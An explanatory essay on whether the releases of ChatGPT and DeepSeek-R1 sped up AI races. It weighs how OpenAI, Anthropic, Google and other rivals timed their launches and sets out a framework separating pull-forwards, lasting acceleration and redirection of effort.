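# How rivals reacted to ChatGPT and DeepSeek-R1, and whether single releases speed up AI races

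## What would it mean for one release to speed up an AI race?

In an AI race, developers, and sometimes states, hurry to build and deploy AI systems for strategic or commercial advantage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that drew on 272 experts, includes this competition among the risks of AI because hurrying makes the release of an unsafe or error-prone system more likely. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), when one company announces a breakthrough, its competitors come under pressure to respond quickly with their own releases, and they often cut short planned safety evaluations.

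Two launches help test that claim. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its model R1 in January 2025. Rivals, meaning other companies with competing models or products, reacted visibly to both. It is harder to tell whether the launches changed what rivals did or whether rivals would have done the same things anyway, and the answer depends partly on what "speeding up" means.

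### The two launches

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot anyone could use for free, on 30 November 2022 as a research preview meant to gather feedback (OpenAI, 2022). The underlying technology was older. OpenAI had fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further for a particular purpose) from a GPT-3.5 model that finished training in early 2022. The company used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method it had already used on an earlier model, InstructGPT. Human trainers wrote sample conversations and ranked the model's answers, and OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model whose scores guided the chatbot's training. OpenAI was also already selling developers access to the same model family. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* introduced the chatbot as part of the GPT-3.5 series, alongside the models davinci-002 and davinci-003.

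On the day ChatGPT launched, MIT Technology Review (2022) noted that it resembled Sparrow, a rival model that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had revealed in September. ChatGPT drew attention because so many people used it so soon. Fortune (2023) reported one million users in as little as five days and, citing the Swiss bank UBS, more than 100 million monthly users in little over two months, which would have made it the fastest-growing consumer app in history.

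DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, trained to work through long intermediate steps before it answers. Users could read those steps, which was unusual then. DeepSeek (2025) claimed that R1 performed on par with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. It released R1 with open weights, so anyone could download and run the trained model, and the licence allowed commercial use. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens (fragments of words) of output on its paid interface. Taboga (2026) notes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that this was less than a tenth of the closest competitor's price. The reported training costs were also low, at about $5.6 million for the underlying base model, excluding earlier research, and about $294,000 for the reinforcement-learning stage. Taboga cites an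 estimate of $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, but warns that DeepSeek's figures were mostly self-reported and that later analysts doubted them.

The wider reaction to R1 came several days after its release. Share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, once usage figures and outside analyses had circulated, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17.0% over that period. Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* reported that DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's App Store over the weekend between those dates. People following the field had earlier notice from a free preview of R1, limited to 50 messages a day, which *Reasoning Revealed* describes as performing comparably to a preview of o1 on several mathematics and problem-solving benchmarks. DeepSeek said then that it would release R1 openly, but gave no date.

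### Pace, caution and the kinds of reaction

Pace is how soon a company develops new systems and how soon it launches them. The two can differ. The model behind ChatGPT finished training in early 2022, but OpenAI didn't release the chatbot to the public until the end of November. A company that already has a finished model can launch months sooner without doing any research faster. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) reported that Google was fast-tracking the rollout of a chatbot based on PaLM, a language model Google had already built. That report is about launch pace and doesn't show whether Google was also developing models faster. After another Chinese release in July 2026, some commentators speculated that US laboratories keep a reserve of trained models to release when a competitor advances. Taboga finds the sequence of launches consistent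 with such a reserve but adds that no public evidence confirms it. If the reserve exists, a quick response to a competitor's launch is weak evidence about how fast anyone is developing new systems.

Caution, meaning the testing, review and safeguards that a company applies before and after a launch, is separate from release timing. A company can launch early without being less cautious if it had already finished its checks and was waiting for a commercial reason to release. It can also keep its original date but drop some of the checks, a change that an observer who looks only at the calendar will miss. *The AI Risk Spectrum* links quicker releases to shorter evaluations, and each part of that claim needs its own evidence.

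When a rival ships a product a few weeks after a famous launch, the timing has four possible explanations. The product may have been due on that date anyway, in which case the launch doesn't explain it. It may be a pull-forward, meaning the company released it earlier than planned but left its later milestones where they were. It may be the first sign of a lasting acceleration, in which later milestones also arrive earlier than they would have. A lasting acceleration requires a change in something that feeds development, such as money, chips, staff or what the engineers know. Finally, it may be the result of redirection, in which the company moves staff, chips or money from other work without raising the total, so this product arrives early and some other project arrives late or never. Outsiders watch the favoured product, so they can easily mistake redirection for acceleration.

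Redirection still matters for a race if it favors the work people worry about. Within two months of ChatGPT's launch, Christiano (2023) defended his 2017–2020 work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. A critic guessed in the comments that ChatGPT alone, by setting off an "arms-race" between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, was worth something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. The critic also guessed that this money would shorten the time to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) three to five times as much per dollar as other AI spending, because more of it was aimed directly at that goal.

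Christiano objected to the unit of measurement. He argued that people had underrated language models and would have corrected this sooner or later, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He thought it more reasonable to ask how many dollars of investment the launch had moved, and how far forward in time. On those terms, he and the critic were closer than they had sounded. Christiano guessed that without the ChatGPT release general AI would have arrived one to four weeks later, and the critic guessed eight to sixteen. Both figures are rough judgements, but weeks of delay are the right thing to estimate. The amount invested is a poor substitute, because it can include money that investors would have spent six months later anyway.

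### Why the replaceability argument depends on this

Developers have a ready answer to the charge that they feed a race. The replaceability argument is that a developer adds little risk by releasing something, because someone else would soon have released the same thing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reasoned along these lines in an email to his board on 1 October 2022, which became public through the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman* and which Willison (2026) reproduces. Altman wanted to release a language model of roughly GPT-3's ability that people could run on their own computers, and to do it "before Stability or someone else does". (Stability AI is the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion.)

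The argument works only if somebody else was close to the same release and the developer's own release did not change what the others did next. The second condition holds if rivals only launched what they had planned, on the dates they had planned. If they pulled launches forward, the developer has brought some products to the public a few months sooner, which may matter little, or may matter a good deal if society needed those months to prepare. If the release caused a lasting acceleration, the argument fails, because everything that follows comes sooner, including systems far more capable than the one the developer released. The argument also fails if the release made rivals less cautious, even if no launch date changed.

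Altman's email implies that rivals would act whether or not OpenAI did, though he also wrote that such a release "helps discourage others" from releasing similarly powerful models and makes it harder for newcomers to raise money. Both can be true in part. But anyone who thinks a release can discourage rivals accepts that releases change rivals' behaviour, and must allow that a release might also spur them on. Another problem arises when every developer measures its own release against whatever is already available, because, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns, small additions to risk can accumulate into a large one. The overall assessment for a given developer also depends on how many others were close behind, and how close they were.

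### Five tests

Five tests help to tell these reactions apart, and each of them can mislead.

1. Had the rival planned or announced the action before the launch? If it had, the action was probably coming anyway, though the earlier plan may have carried a later date. The launch day can also be the wrong cut-off. DeepSeek showed a preview of R1 and promised an open release before January 2025, so a plan that a competitor drew up in the meantime could already have been a response.

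2. What do internal documents and participants report, as against public statements? Companies have reasons to look unhurried and, in front of investors, reasons to look quick. A week after R1's release Altman called it an impressive model and promised, as Axios reported, that OpenAI would "obviously deliver much better models". That fits every kind of reaction, including none. A dated internal email that names a competitor is much better evidence, although its writer may have been trying to win over a board.

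3. Does the action depart from the existing trend? A price cut means little if the company had been cutting prices at the same rate for two years, and the same goes for a rise in capital spending (money for long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips). The test needs several points before the launch to draw the trend from, which young products seldom have.

4. Did companies less exposed to the launch act the same way? If a firm that sells no chatbot raised its spending as much as one that does, a common cause such as better chips is the likelier explanation. The difficulty is that a launch on ChatGPT's scale may have left nobody unexposed. Timing alone cannot replace the comparison: the days in which share prices fell after R1 were also part of an earnings season, and Taboga for that reason declines to treat the falls as effects of the release.

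5. Did later milestones move too? Only this test separates a pull-forward from a lasting acceleration. It is also the slowest, and by the time the later milestones arrive, other launches and other funding rounds have had their own influence on them.

### An invented example

Suppose Company A releases a popular chatbot on 10 January. Company B has its own chatbot, which it plans to release on 15 May, and a more capable model due on 15 December. After A's launch, B hurries its chatbot out on 15 February, three months early, and newspapers report a race. B still releases the more capable model on 15 December, as planned.

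On those dates, A's release caused a pull-forward. For three months the public had a product it would otherwise have lacked, and from May onward the world looks much as it would have without A's release. If B's next model had come at a different time, the conclusion could be different.

| B's next model ships | Against the December plan | Months after the chatbot (plan: 7) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
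| 15 February, a year after the chatbot | 2 months late | 12 | The early launch cost B time later on |
| 15 December | On time | 10 | Pull-forward |
| 15 October | 2 months early | 8 | Lasting acceleration, with part of the gain lost |
| 15 September | 3 months early | 7 | Lasting acceleration; the whole schedule moved up once |
| 15 July | 5 months early | 5 | Lasting acceleration; B is now working faster |

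In the September row, B gains three months and keeps them, but the interval between its launches is still what it had planned. In the July row, the interval is shorter than planned, and if that continues, B's gain will grow with every model over several years.

Release dates can also hide how B sped up its launches. Suppose B finished training the December model in August, as planned, and had set aside four months for testing. If B releases it in October after two months of testing, it has launched sooner by being less cautious, without developing the model any faster. Cutting testing can save at most four months, so B cannot keep gaining time this way for long. Or suppose B met the July date by moving engineers off a speech system, which delayed that system from September to the following March. B has redirected its effort without increasing its total work, but someone who tracked only chatbots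 would conclude that its total work had grown.

All of these verdicts use B's plan as the counterfactual, but plans can slip. If B usually ships products two months behind its internal schedule, then without A it would have released the chatbot in July and the next model the following February. Shipping the model on 15 December, which looked like a pull-forward with no lasting effect, would then be two months of lasting acceleration.

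## Why did OpenAI release ChatGPT in November 2022?

OpenAI may have launched ChatGPT in reaction to Anthropic, a rival AI developer that had released nothing. Dario Amodei, formerly OpenAI's vice president of research, founded Anthropic with several colleagues after leaving OpenAI in late 2020. Accounts of the race usually start with ChatGPT and Google's alarm at it, but if OpenAI was itself reacting to a rival, the five tests apply to OpenAI first.

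### A rumour in mid-November

The fullest account of the decision is a Reuters story from June 2026, carried by BNN Bloomberg as *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) and by Daily Sabah in a lightly reworded form. According to Reuters, OpenAI had two overlapping projects in 2022. Some employees were building a "super-assistant" on the company's most advanced models, while John Schulman, a co-founder, was working on a chat interface. At one point officials considered launching the assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. Then, in mid-November, OpenAI heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and Altman told staff to have one ready as quickly as possible. One person remembered the change as sudden: "we got to ship this in two weeks". OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November.

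Reuters's account of the March idea and Altman's order comes from four people it does not name. Schulman did not respond to a request for comment, and both companies declined to discuss the rivalry between their chief executives. Reuters cites no email or memo from that November. The nearest dated document is Altman's October email to his board about getting ahead of Stability AI, written about six weeks before the rumours. That email concerned a different product and competitor, but it makes the order to hurry easier to believe. It also suggests that Altman was already inclined to hurry when he heard the rumour, so another rival's plans might have had the same effect a month or two later.

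OpenAI staff most likely spent the two weeks finishing and packaging something they already had. Reuters describes Altman's order both as an instruction to fast-track a competing product and as an instruction to develop a chatbot. The first description fits the technical record better, because the underlying GPT-3.5 model was already months old and OpenAI could hardly have collected all the human feedback for fine-tuning it in two weeks.

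### What three and a half months measures

GPT-4 did come out in March 2023, on the 14th. A joint launch that day would have come 104 days, or about three and a half months, after 30 November. Reuters gives only the month that officials had in mind, so the gap could have been anything from 91 to 121 days.

The figure measures how much earlier OpenAI released a chatbot to the public than it would have under one option that officials discussed, not how much faster its research went. OpenAI still released GPT-4 in the month that officials had been considering, so the early launch brought the chatbot forward without speeding up the next model, at least on OpenAI's own schedule. But one later milestone is thin evidence, and by November GPT-4 was probably too far along for a product launch to change its release date much.

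Considering a date "at one point" also doesn't mean scheduling it. The assistant might have been delayed past March, in which case the rumour brought the launch forward by more than three and a half months. Or OpenAI might have released Schulman's interface on its own in December or January, in which case the rumour moved the date by only a few weeks.

If OpenAI had waited until March 2023, the public's first mass-market chatbot would have run on GPT-4. Launching early gave people fifteen weeks with a weaker system first. People who think society adapts better in small steps will see that as a benefit, but those who think the launch mainly alarmed competitors will not.

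Fifteen weeks can be compared with the delays to general AI that Christiano (one to four weeks) and his critic (eight to sixteen) guessed at. If the boom in attention and money had begun fifteen weeks later and then run the same course, everything that depends on it would have been delayed by fifteen weeks, close to the top of the critic's range. Christiano's range assumes that most of what sets the pace of AI, such as better chips and research already under way, did not depend on the boom. Reuters suggests that the boom might not have arrived so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies. If the March idea is a fair guide, it would have arrived a few months later.

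### A race, or a minor preview?

There is good evidence that OpenAI expected little from ChatGPT. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) reported that OpenAI had worried the chatbot would be a dud. The team called it a "low-key research preview". Liam Fedus, OpenAI's head of post-training (the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant), said that "it couldn't even do arithmetic".

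Earlier reporting supports this. Willison (2023) recommended *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, published in November 2023 by the journalists Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel, for details he had not seen elsewhere. The same day, he quoted an account of a launch so quiet that many employees not directly involved, including people in safety functions, did not realise it had happened. According to one employee, some of those who did know had bet on how many people would use the tool in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, about a tenth of the number that OpenAI's president announced after five days.

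Hao was researching a book on OpenAI when the article appeared, so the two draw largely on the same reporting and do little to confirm each other. Outsiders cannot tell whether the employees who spoke to her in 2023 include any of the four who spoke to Reuters.

A company that expects little from a product can still rush to release it, because it has little to lose by rushing and would be embarrassed to come second to a rival. Calling the product a preview leaves the company with even less to lose, since people expect less of a preview. Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, an extract from an article for the third anniversary of the launch, reports that some employees were nervous about rushing out something unfinished, but Altman went ahead, hoping to beat a competitor to market and see how ordinary people would use the company's AI. Managers told staff not to present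 it as a product launch.

OpenAI's launch post and Fedus, both on the record, support the account that ChatGPT was released as a modest preview. Only unnamed sources say that a rumour about a competitor set the launch date. OpenAI's silence on this is weak evidence against their account, because the company had little reason to admit it. Employees who talk to reporters can have grievances, but four people described the same order and OpenAI did launch two weeks later, which is fairly strong evidence about timing. Nothing in the launch post or Fedus's comments contradicts it. The rumour probably did move the date, but the low expectations for the release count against the stronger claim that OpenAI meant to set off the scramble that followed.

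Two former OpenAI board members testified about the launch in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, but the testimony quoted here does not settle the question of motive. Shivon Zilis testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Helen Toner testified that the directors learned of the launch on social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026).

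Both statements are about how the board found out. Managers rushing to release ChatGPT in two weeks might well have failed to tell the board, but so might managers who thought the preview too small to mention. Neither witness was disinterested. Zilis works for Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, and is the mother of four of his children, and Toner sat on the board that dismissed Altman in 2023.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified that her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Khaleej Times also reported that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive, which makes it harder to dismiss her criticism as hostility. If she is right, Altman may have described the release to some employees as part of a race and to others as a research exercise, and both groups could be honestly reporting what he told them.

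### Why Anthropic held Claude back

Anthropic had an unreleased chatbot model months before ChatGPT came out. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. It said that it generally does not publish research that improves what models can do, because it does not want to speed up progress, and that it tries to be thoughtful even about demonstrations. It had therefore decided to "prioritize using it for safety research rather than public deployments". Anthropic wrote that it began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. The chatbot launched that March, three to four months after ChatGPT.

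Amodei put it more bluntly on a podcast in February 2026. He said Anthropic had feared that releasing its model would "kick off an arms race" and leave the company too little time to build such systems safely, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). After someone else released a chatbot, Anthropic concluded that the arms race had started and felt free to launch. He called the held-back model a "one-time overhang" and estimated that "probably the world gained a few months". He also called the decision "very commercially expensive" because Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI. Reuters supports that last point, reporting that Anthropic spent about three years catching up with OpenAI.

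The two explanations are compatible, though the one from 2023 is mainly about research and the one from 2026 is mainly about racing. Both came after ChatGPT's success, when restraint had become something to be proud of. Anthropic may have had a practical reason as well as a principled one. It was little more than a year old in the spring of 2022 and may not have been ready to run a service for millions of people.

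According to Hao's book, Amodei had already argued at OpenAI for training larger language models as fast as possible without releasing them immediately, so that the company would build up a lead. OpenAI still opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020. With Claude, Amodei was in charge of both the training and the release decision. But a developer that trains quickly and releases slowly gains time only while its competitors also hold off, and they may hear what it has built.

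### Did holding Claude back slow the race?

Amodei thinks Anthropic's decision to delay the release of Claude slowed the AI race by a few months. Toner took a similar view in a paper she co-wrote at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The paper treats the delay as a costly signal of Anthropic's commitment to safety, in contrast to the corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to provoke. Others who defend Anthropic argue that OpenAI is responsible for the wave of hype that followed, because it chose to release its chatbot and Anthropic did not.

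Critics reply that Anthropic held back only from the last step. In an online discussion of the company's record, one critic suspected, with only about 30% confidence, that news of Claude's abilities had leaked to OpenAI employees and that ChatGPT was largely a response. The accounts of the four people who spoke to Reuters make it much more likely that Anthropic's work prompted the launch, though they describe a rumour about a project, not a leak about what the model could do.

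The same discussion included a useful ranking of what a developer can do, from least to most likely to speed up a race: build nothing, build something and keep it completely secret, build something that competitors hear about, demonstrate it publicly, or release it. Whatever Anthropic intended, it ended up in the middle, because competitors heard about what it had built.

The two sides compare what happened with different alternatives. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic could have released Claude at the end of June 2022.

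| What Anthropic does | When a mass-market chatbot appears | Compared with 30 November 2022 | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases Claude in June | 30 June 2022 | 5 months earlier | Claude catches on as ChatGPT later did |
| Holds Claude back, and a rumour reaches OpenAI | 30 November 2022 | This is what happened | |
| Never builds Claude, or keeps it completely secret | 14 March 2023 | 3½ months later | OpenAI keeps to March, and no other rival alarms it |

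Amodei's "few months" fairly describes the difference between the first row and the second. The critics are comparing the second row with the third, where Anthropic's work brings the boom forward. Both can be right, and the numbers are similar in size. The first two rows are the relevant ones for deciding whether to release a finished model, but someone deciding whether to found a safety-minded competitor and train the model also needs the third. In that comparison, Anthropic's restraint looks more like partly undoing an effect that its own project had caused.

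The assumption in the first row is doubtful. OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3.5 models in 2022 without causing a boom, and Anthropic was a young company with a much smaller public profile. If Claude would have drawn only mild interest in June, holding it back achieved nothing. But OpenAI's own staff didn't foresee the effect of a free chat window, so it is hard to be confident that Claude would have flopped. A June launch by Anthropic would also have given OpenAI, which already had a trained GPT-3.5, the same reason to hurry that it apparently had in November.

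The third row also has a weakness, because if Altman was worried about competition from Stability AI in October, he might have found another reason to launch before March.

The dates also qualify the claim that an unreleased model is enough to provoke a rival. Claude existed from the spring, but OpenAI did not rush for about half a year. DeepMind revealed Sparrow in September, but Reuters describes no response from OpenAI until mid-November. Perhaps OpenAI had not heard about Claude before then. But Altman acted on a rumour that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, which was news more about a coming product than about a capable model.

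The difference matters to anyone who wants to hold a model back without prompting a competitor to release one. If OpenAI feared what Claude could do, Anthropic's mistake was letting word get out, and tighter secrecy would have helped. If OpenAI feared that Anthropic was about to launch, secrecy made things worse, and a public statement that no launch was coming might have calmed Altman, if he believed it. In that case, OpenAI hurried to beat a launch that Anthropic says it had decided against. Anthropic described that decision in *Core Views* in March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT's release.

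## How did Google, Microsoft, Meta and Baidu respond to ChatGPT?

ChatGPT probably changed what Google did more than it changed what Microsoft, Meta or Baidu, the company behind China's largest search engine, did. Google opened a chatbot to the public within four months and combined its two AI laboratories a month later. Google had had the chatbot technology since 2021, so ChatGPT mainly led it to release a chatbot sooner. If ChatGPT sped up Google's work in a lasting way, it was most likely through the merger and the Gemini models that came out of it. Microsoft was testing a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, before ChatGPT came out, and Meta was already giving language models to researchers. Baidu announced a chatbot quickly but didn't open it to everyone until the end of August.

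| Date | Step | Days after ChatGPT | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2022 | Press reports Google's "code red" | 21 | Redirection |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces Bard | 68 | Pull-forward |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft announces the new Bing | 69 | Largely planned, perhaps weeks early |
| 24 February 2023 | Meta announces LLaMA | 86 | Planned |
| 27 February 2023 | Meta forms a generative AI group | 89 | Redirection |
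| 16 March 2023 | Baidu shows Ernie Bot | 106 | Pull-forward of the announcement |
| 21 March 2023 | Google opens Bard to the public | 111 | Pull-forward |
| 20 April 2023 | Google merges Brain and DeepMind | 141 | Possible lasting acceleration |
| 6 December 2023 | Google launches Gemini | 371 | Possible lasting acceleration |

### What Google had, and why it had not shipped

In 2017 Google researchers invented the transformer, the neural-network design behind ChatGPT and its competitors. Google announced LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation, in May 2021, and a larger general-purpose model, PaLM, in April 2022. It let the public try LaMDA only through an app called AI Test Kitchen. 9to5Google's *Google looking into AI chat space for 2023* (2022) described the app's three demos as much more limited than ChatGPT. Google also gave a few outsiders access to experimental tools.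 The novelist Robin Sloan tried a writing assistant from Google's researchers and decided it was of little use to him (Fortune, 2023).

Google's executives said they were holding back because of concerns about accuracy. At a staff meeting in December 2022, employees worried that Google was falling behind despite having similar technology. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, answered that such systems "can make stuff up", and joked that one might say elephants lay the largest eggs. According to iiab.live's *Bard (chatbot)*, a weak source because it is a 2023 copy of a Wikipedia article, Dean and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also said Google faced a greater "reputational risk" than the much smaller OpenAI.

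Google also had a commercial reason for caution about chatbots. Kahn (2023) reported in *Inside Google's scramble to reinvent its $160 billion search business* that search brought in more than $160 billion in 2022, about 60% of the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Most of that money comes from advertisers, and a chatbot that answers in a few sentences leaves less room for ads and gives people less reason to click on them. Former employees told Kahn about a third obstacle, the amount of red tape involved in improving even an existing feature.

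ChatGPT's success would have affected each of these reasons differently, so it matters which weighed most. It did not make LaMDA more accurate. Jack Krawczyk, who had wanted to use LaMDA in Google's voice assistant and later became a senior product director for Bard, told Kahn that unreliable answers had held the idea back. In July 2023, when Bard was already on the market, he said the problem was still far from solved. Google therefore launched Bard with a fault it had earlier treated as a reason not to launch.

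In the meantime, Google had gained evidence that people would use a chatbot that makes mistakes. Krawczyk said his colleagues had been waiting for signs that users were ready and began to see them in the autumn of 2022. Pichai said that Google had known how capable OpenAI's team was but that the public's reception of ChatGPT surprised him. He could not have learned how the public would react from LaMDA while it stayed inside the company. OpenAI had also taken the embarrassment of releasing a flawed chatbot first, which made it less risky for the next company to do the same.

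If advertising was the main obstacle, ChatGPT weakened it in another way, because withholding chat from Google's users protected search revenue only while nobody else offered it to them. Google kept Bard separate from its search engine at launch, so the worry about advertising evidently remained. Under either explanation, ChatGPT led Google to reverse its decision not to launch, which it could do within weeks because the model already existed.

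### The code red

Google still sounded unhurried in public in mid-December. 9to5Google reported on 14 December that Pichai had told the staff meeting that Google needed to be "bold and responsible" and that 2023 would be a "point of inflection" for AI in conversation and search. He may have been describing an existing plan or announcing a new one, but either way he expected to launch something in 2023.

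A week later the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Grant and Metz, who had obtained a memo and an audio recording, wrote that Pichai had "upended the work of numerous groups" to respond to ChatGPT. Google had reassigned staff from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to build AI prototypes and products until a conference expected in May.

Pichai later denied having issued a code red. Search Engine Journal's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Talks Bard & The Future Of Search* recounts that he said on the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* that other people had probably sent emails using the phrase, and confirmed that he was urging teams to move fast. His denial concerns only the label, so it doesn't contradict the reports of reassignments. The internal memo and recording, leaked within three weeks of the launch, are strong evidence of the company's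 motives, and better evidence than what its chief executive said on a podcast the following spring.

Much of the work that Google sped up was not new. The May deadline was Google I/O, the company's annual conference. The Times reported that staff would also build image-generation tools, but Li, in *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned*, pointed out that Google had already described such tools and planned to add them to AI Test Kitchen. Google also planned to sell LaMDA to other businesses through its cloud service, and it considered limiting prototypes to 500,000 users, so even in an emergency it was thinking of something between a small trial and a launch on ChatGPT's scale.

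Early in 2023, The Decoder relayed a New York Times report that Google planned more than 20 AI products for the year. It also relayed a Bloomberg report, whose sources said that Google wanted every service with more than a billion users to include generative AI (AI that produces text, images and the like) within months. Many of the 20 products had probably been in development for some time, since Google could hardly have come up with them all in a few weeks. The order covering the billion-user services looks more like a real change, because it committed teams that didn't work on chatbots.

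Google's code red is best described as a redirection of effort. Google moved staff between projects, and on 20 January 2023 Alphabet announced about 12,000 job cuts, roughly 6% of its staff. Some projects must have lost people to the AI work, but few outsiders were watching those projects.

The evidence that a falling share price forced Google to respond to ChatGPT is weaker than it looks. Kahn noted that Alphabet's shares fell 12% in the five weeks between ChatGPT's release and New Year's Day, but the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy with technology companies, fell almost 9% over the same weeks. ChatGPT can account for only the difference of a few percentage points, and Alphabet had other troubles, including a weak advertising market.

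Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, also came back. They had given up day-to-day roles in 2019 but still controlled most of Alphabet's voting shares. Tabahriti's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* cites a Times report that Google had asked them for help and that they had met executives to discuss AI strategy. By the summer Brin was reportedly writing code.

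Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs, told Kahn that the two men were excited rather than alarmed. Brin later gave a more personal reason for returning. At Stanford in December 2025, he said that he had felt himself "spiraling" after stepping back, and that he began going in to work when the offices reopened to employees (Fortune, 2026). He might have returned in 2023 without ChatGPT, but the strategy meetings took place within weeks of its launch and were about how to respond to it, so boredom is a less likely explanation for them.

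### A hundred days to Bard

Google gave its team 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT, according to Quartz's summary of a March 2025 WIRED article. WIRED spoke to more than 50 current and former Google employees for the article. Sissie Hsiao, the vice president in charge of the product, described the instruction as "quality over speed, but fast".

Bard's release date fits the 100-day deadline. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March 2023, 100 days after 11 December, which fell between ChatGPT's launch and the report of a code red. If the count began in the second week of December, Hsiao's team finished almost exactly on time. Google already had a language model, LaMDA, so the team could work on the product around it and on collecting the human ratings that developers use to fine-tune a chatbot. To catch up with OpenAI, which already had a large supply of conversations from ChatGPT's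 users, Google hired contractors to rate Bard's answers.

Pichai announced Bard before the public could use it. On an earnings call in early February, he promised investors that Google would release its newest AI to the public "very soon" (Bove, 2023, *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*). On 6 February he wrote that Google was opening Bard to "trusted testers" and would make it more widely available in the coming weeks (Pichai, 2023, *An important next step on our AI journey*). Bard ran on a lightweight version of LaMDA that needed much less computing power, so Google could offer it to more people.

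Microsoft presented its new Bing on 7 February, the day after Google announced Bard, which makes it difficult to say which competitor Google was answering. ChatGPT explains why Google was building Bard in December and January, but the choice of 6 February looks like an attempt to speak before Microsoft did. Moving an announcement took Google little effort. The public could not use Bard until 43 days later, so treating 6 February as its launch date would overstate by 43 days how far Google brought the release forward.

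A sample answer in the announcement wrongly claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope, launched in 2021, had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. A telescope on Earth had done so in 2004. Hsiao called the error "an innocent mistake". Kahn wrote that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value in the 48 hours after journalists reported it. Investors were also reacting to Microsoft's event during those hours, and Google gave an underwhelming presentation in Paris on 8 February. The error probably caused some of the loss, but the fall over those 48 hours doesn't show how much came from the error and how much from the impression that Microsoft had overtaken Google.

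When Bard opened to the public, Pichai warned that "things will go wrong" (Prakash, 2023, *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes*). Users mostly preferred OpenAI's products. According to The Decoder, Pichai compared Bard to a "souped-up Civic" racing against sports cars and said that Google had deliberately begun with a small model to learn what people asked before improving it. Google updated Bard's logic and mathematics soon afterwards, and had moved it to PaLM 2, a successor to PaLM, by the May conference.

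Pichai has suggested that ChatGPT brought Bard's launch forward by perhaps a few months. At Salesforce's Dreamforce conference in autumn 2025, he said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). He added that the chatbot had not yet reached a standard at which people would have accepted it from Google.

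Pichai did not say when the few months he mentioned would start. If they started at ChatGPT's launch, they would end in spring 2023, when Bard actually opened, so ChatGPT hardly changed Google's timing. If they started at Bard's launch, they would end in the summer or autumn of 2023, so ChatGPT brought Bard forward by a few months. Google's May conference would have been an obvious occasion to launch a chatbot, and Bard opened 50 days before it.

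Pichai also has a reason to make the gap look small, since a chief executive who was months away from launching looks better than one who did not intend to launch. The Hans India's *Sundar Pichai Admits Google Was Ready for ChatGPT but Moved Too Cautiously* took his remarks to mean that the chatbot was nearly ready and that Google did not lack the capability. But by November 2022 Google had kept LaMDA from general release for 18 months, and had shown it at its last two May conferences while giving the public little or no access. Another cautious demonstration in May 2023 would have been more consistent with that record than a full launch. A reasonable guess is that ChatGPT brought Google's launch forward by between two months and a year, though the longer estimate assumes that no other company would have pushed Google to launch sooner.

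Without ChatGPT, another company probably would have prompted Google to respond. In the same remarks, Pichai said that when ChatGPT launched he was excited because "I knew the window had shifted". OpenAI shifted it first, but Microsoft was preparing to put a stronger model than ChatGPT's into a search engine, Google's own market. Google would have faced that challenge in the first half of 2023 even if ChatGPT had never come out. Bing would then have alarmed Google only some months later than ChatGPT did, so ChatGPT likely brought Bard's release forward by an amount nearer the short end of the range.

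All of this concerns launch pace, since Bard opened on a smaller version of a model that Google had announced almost two years before.

### One laboratory instead of two

The merger of Google's two AI laboratories changed who trained its models and with how many chips. The laboratories were Google Brain in California and DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014. Both were building large language models. In *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, a 2026 conversation published by The Transcript Desk, Dean and Oriol Vinyals recalled that Dean was helping to steer PaLM and PaLM 2 at Brain while Vinyals led similar efforts at DeepMind. Dean wrote a half-page memo arguing that it was "silly" to divide the company's ideas and computing power in this way. The name Gemini, Latin for twins, refers to the two teams.

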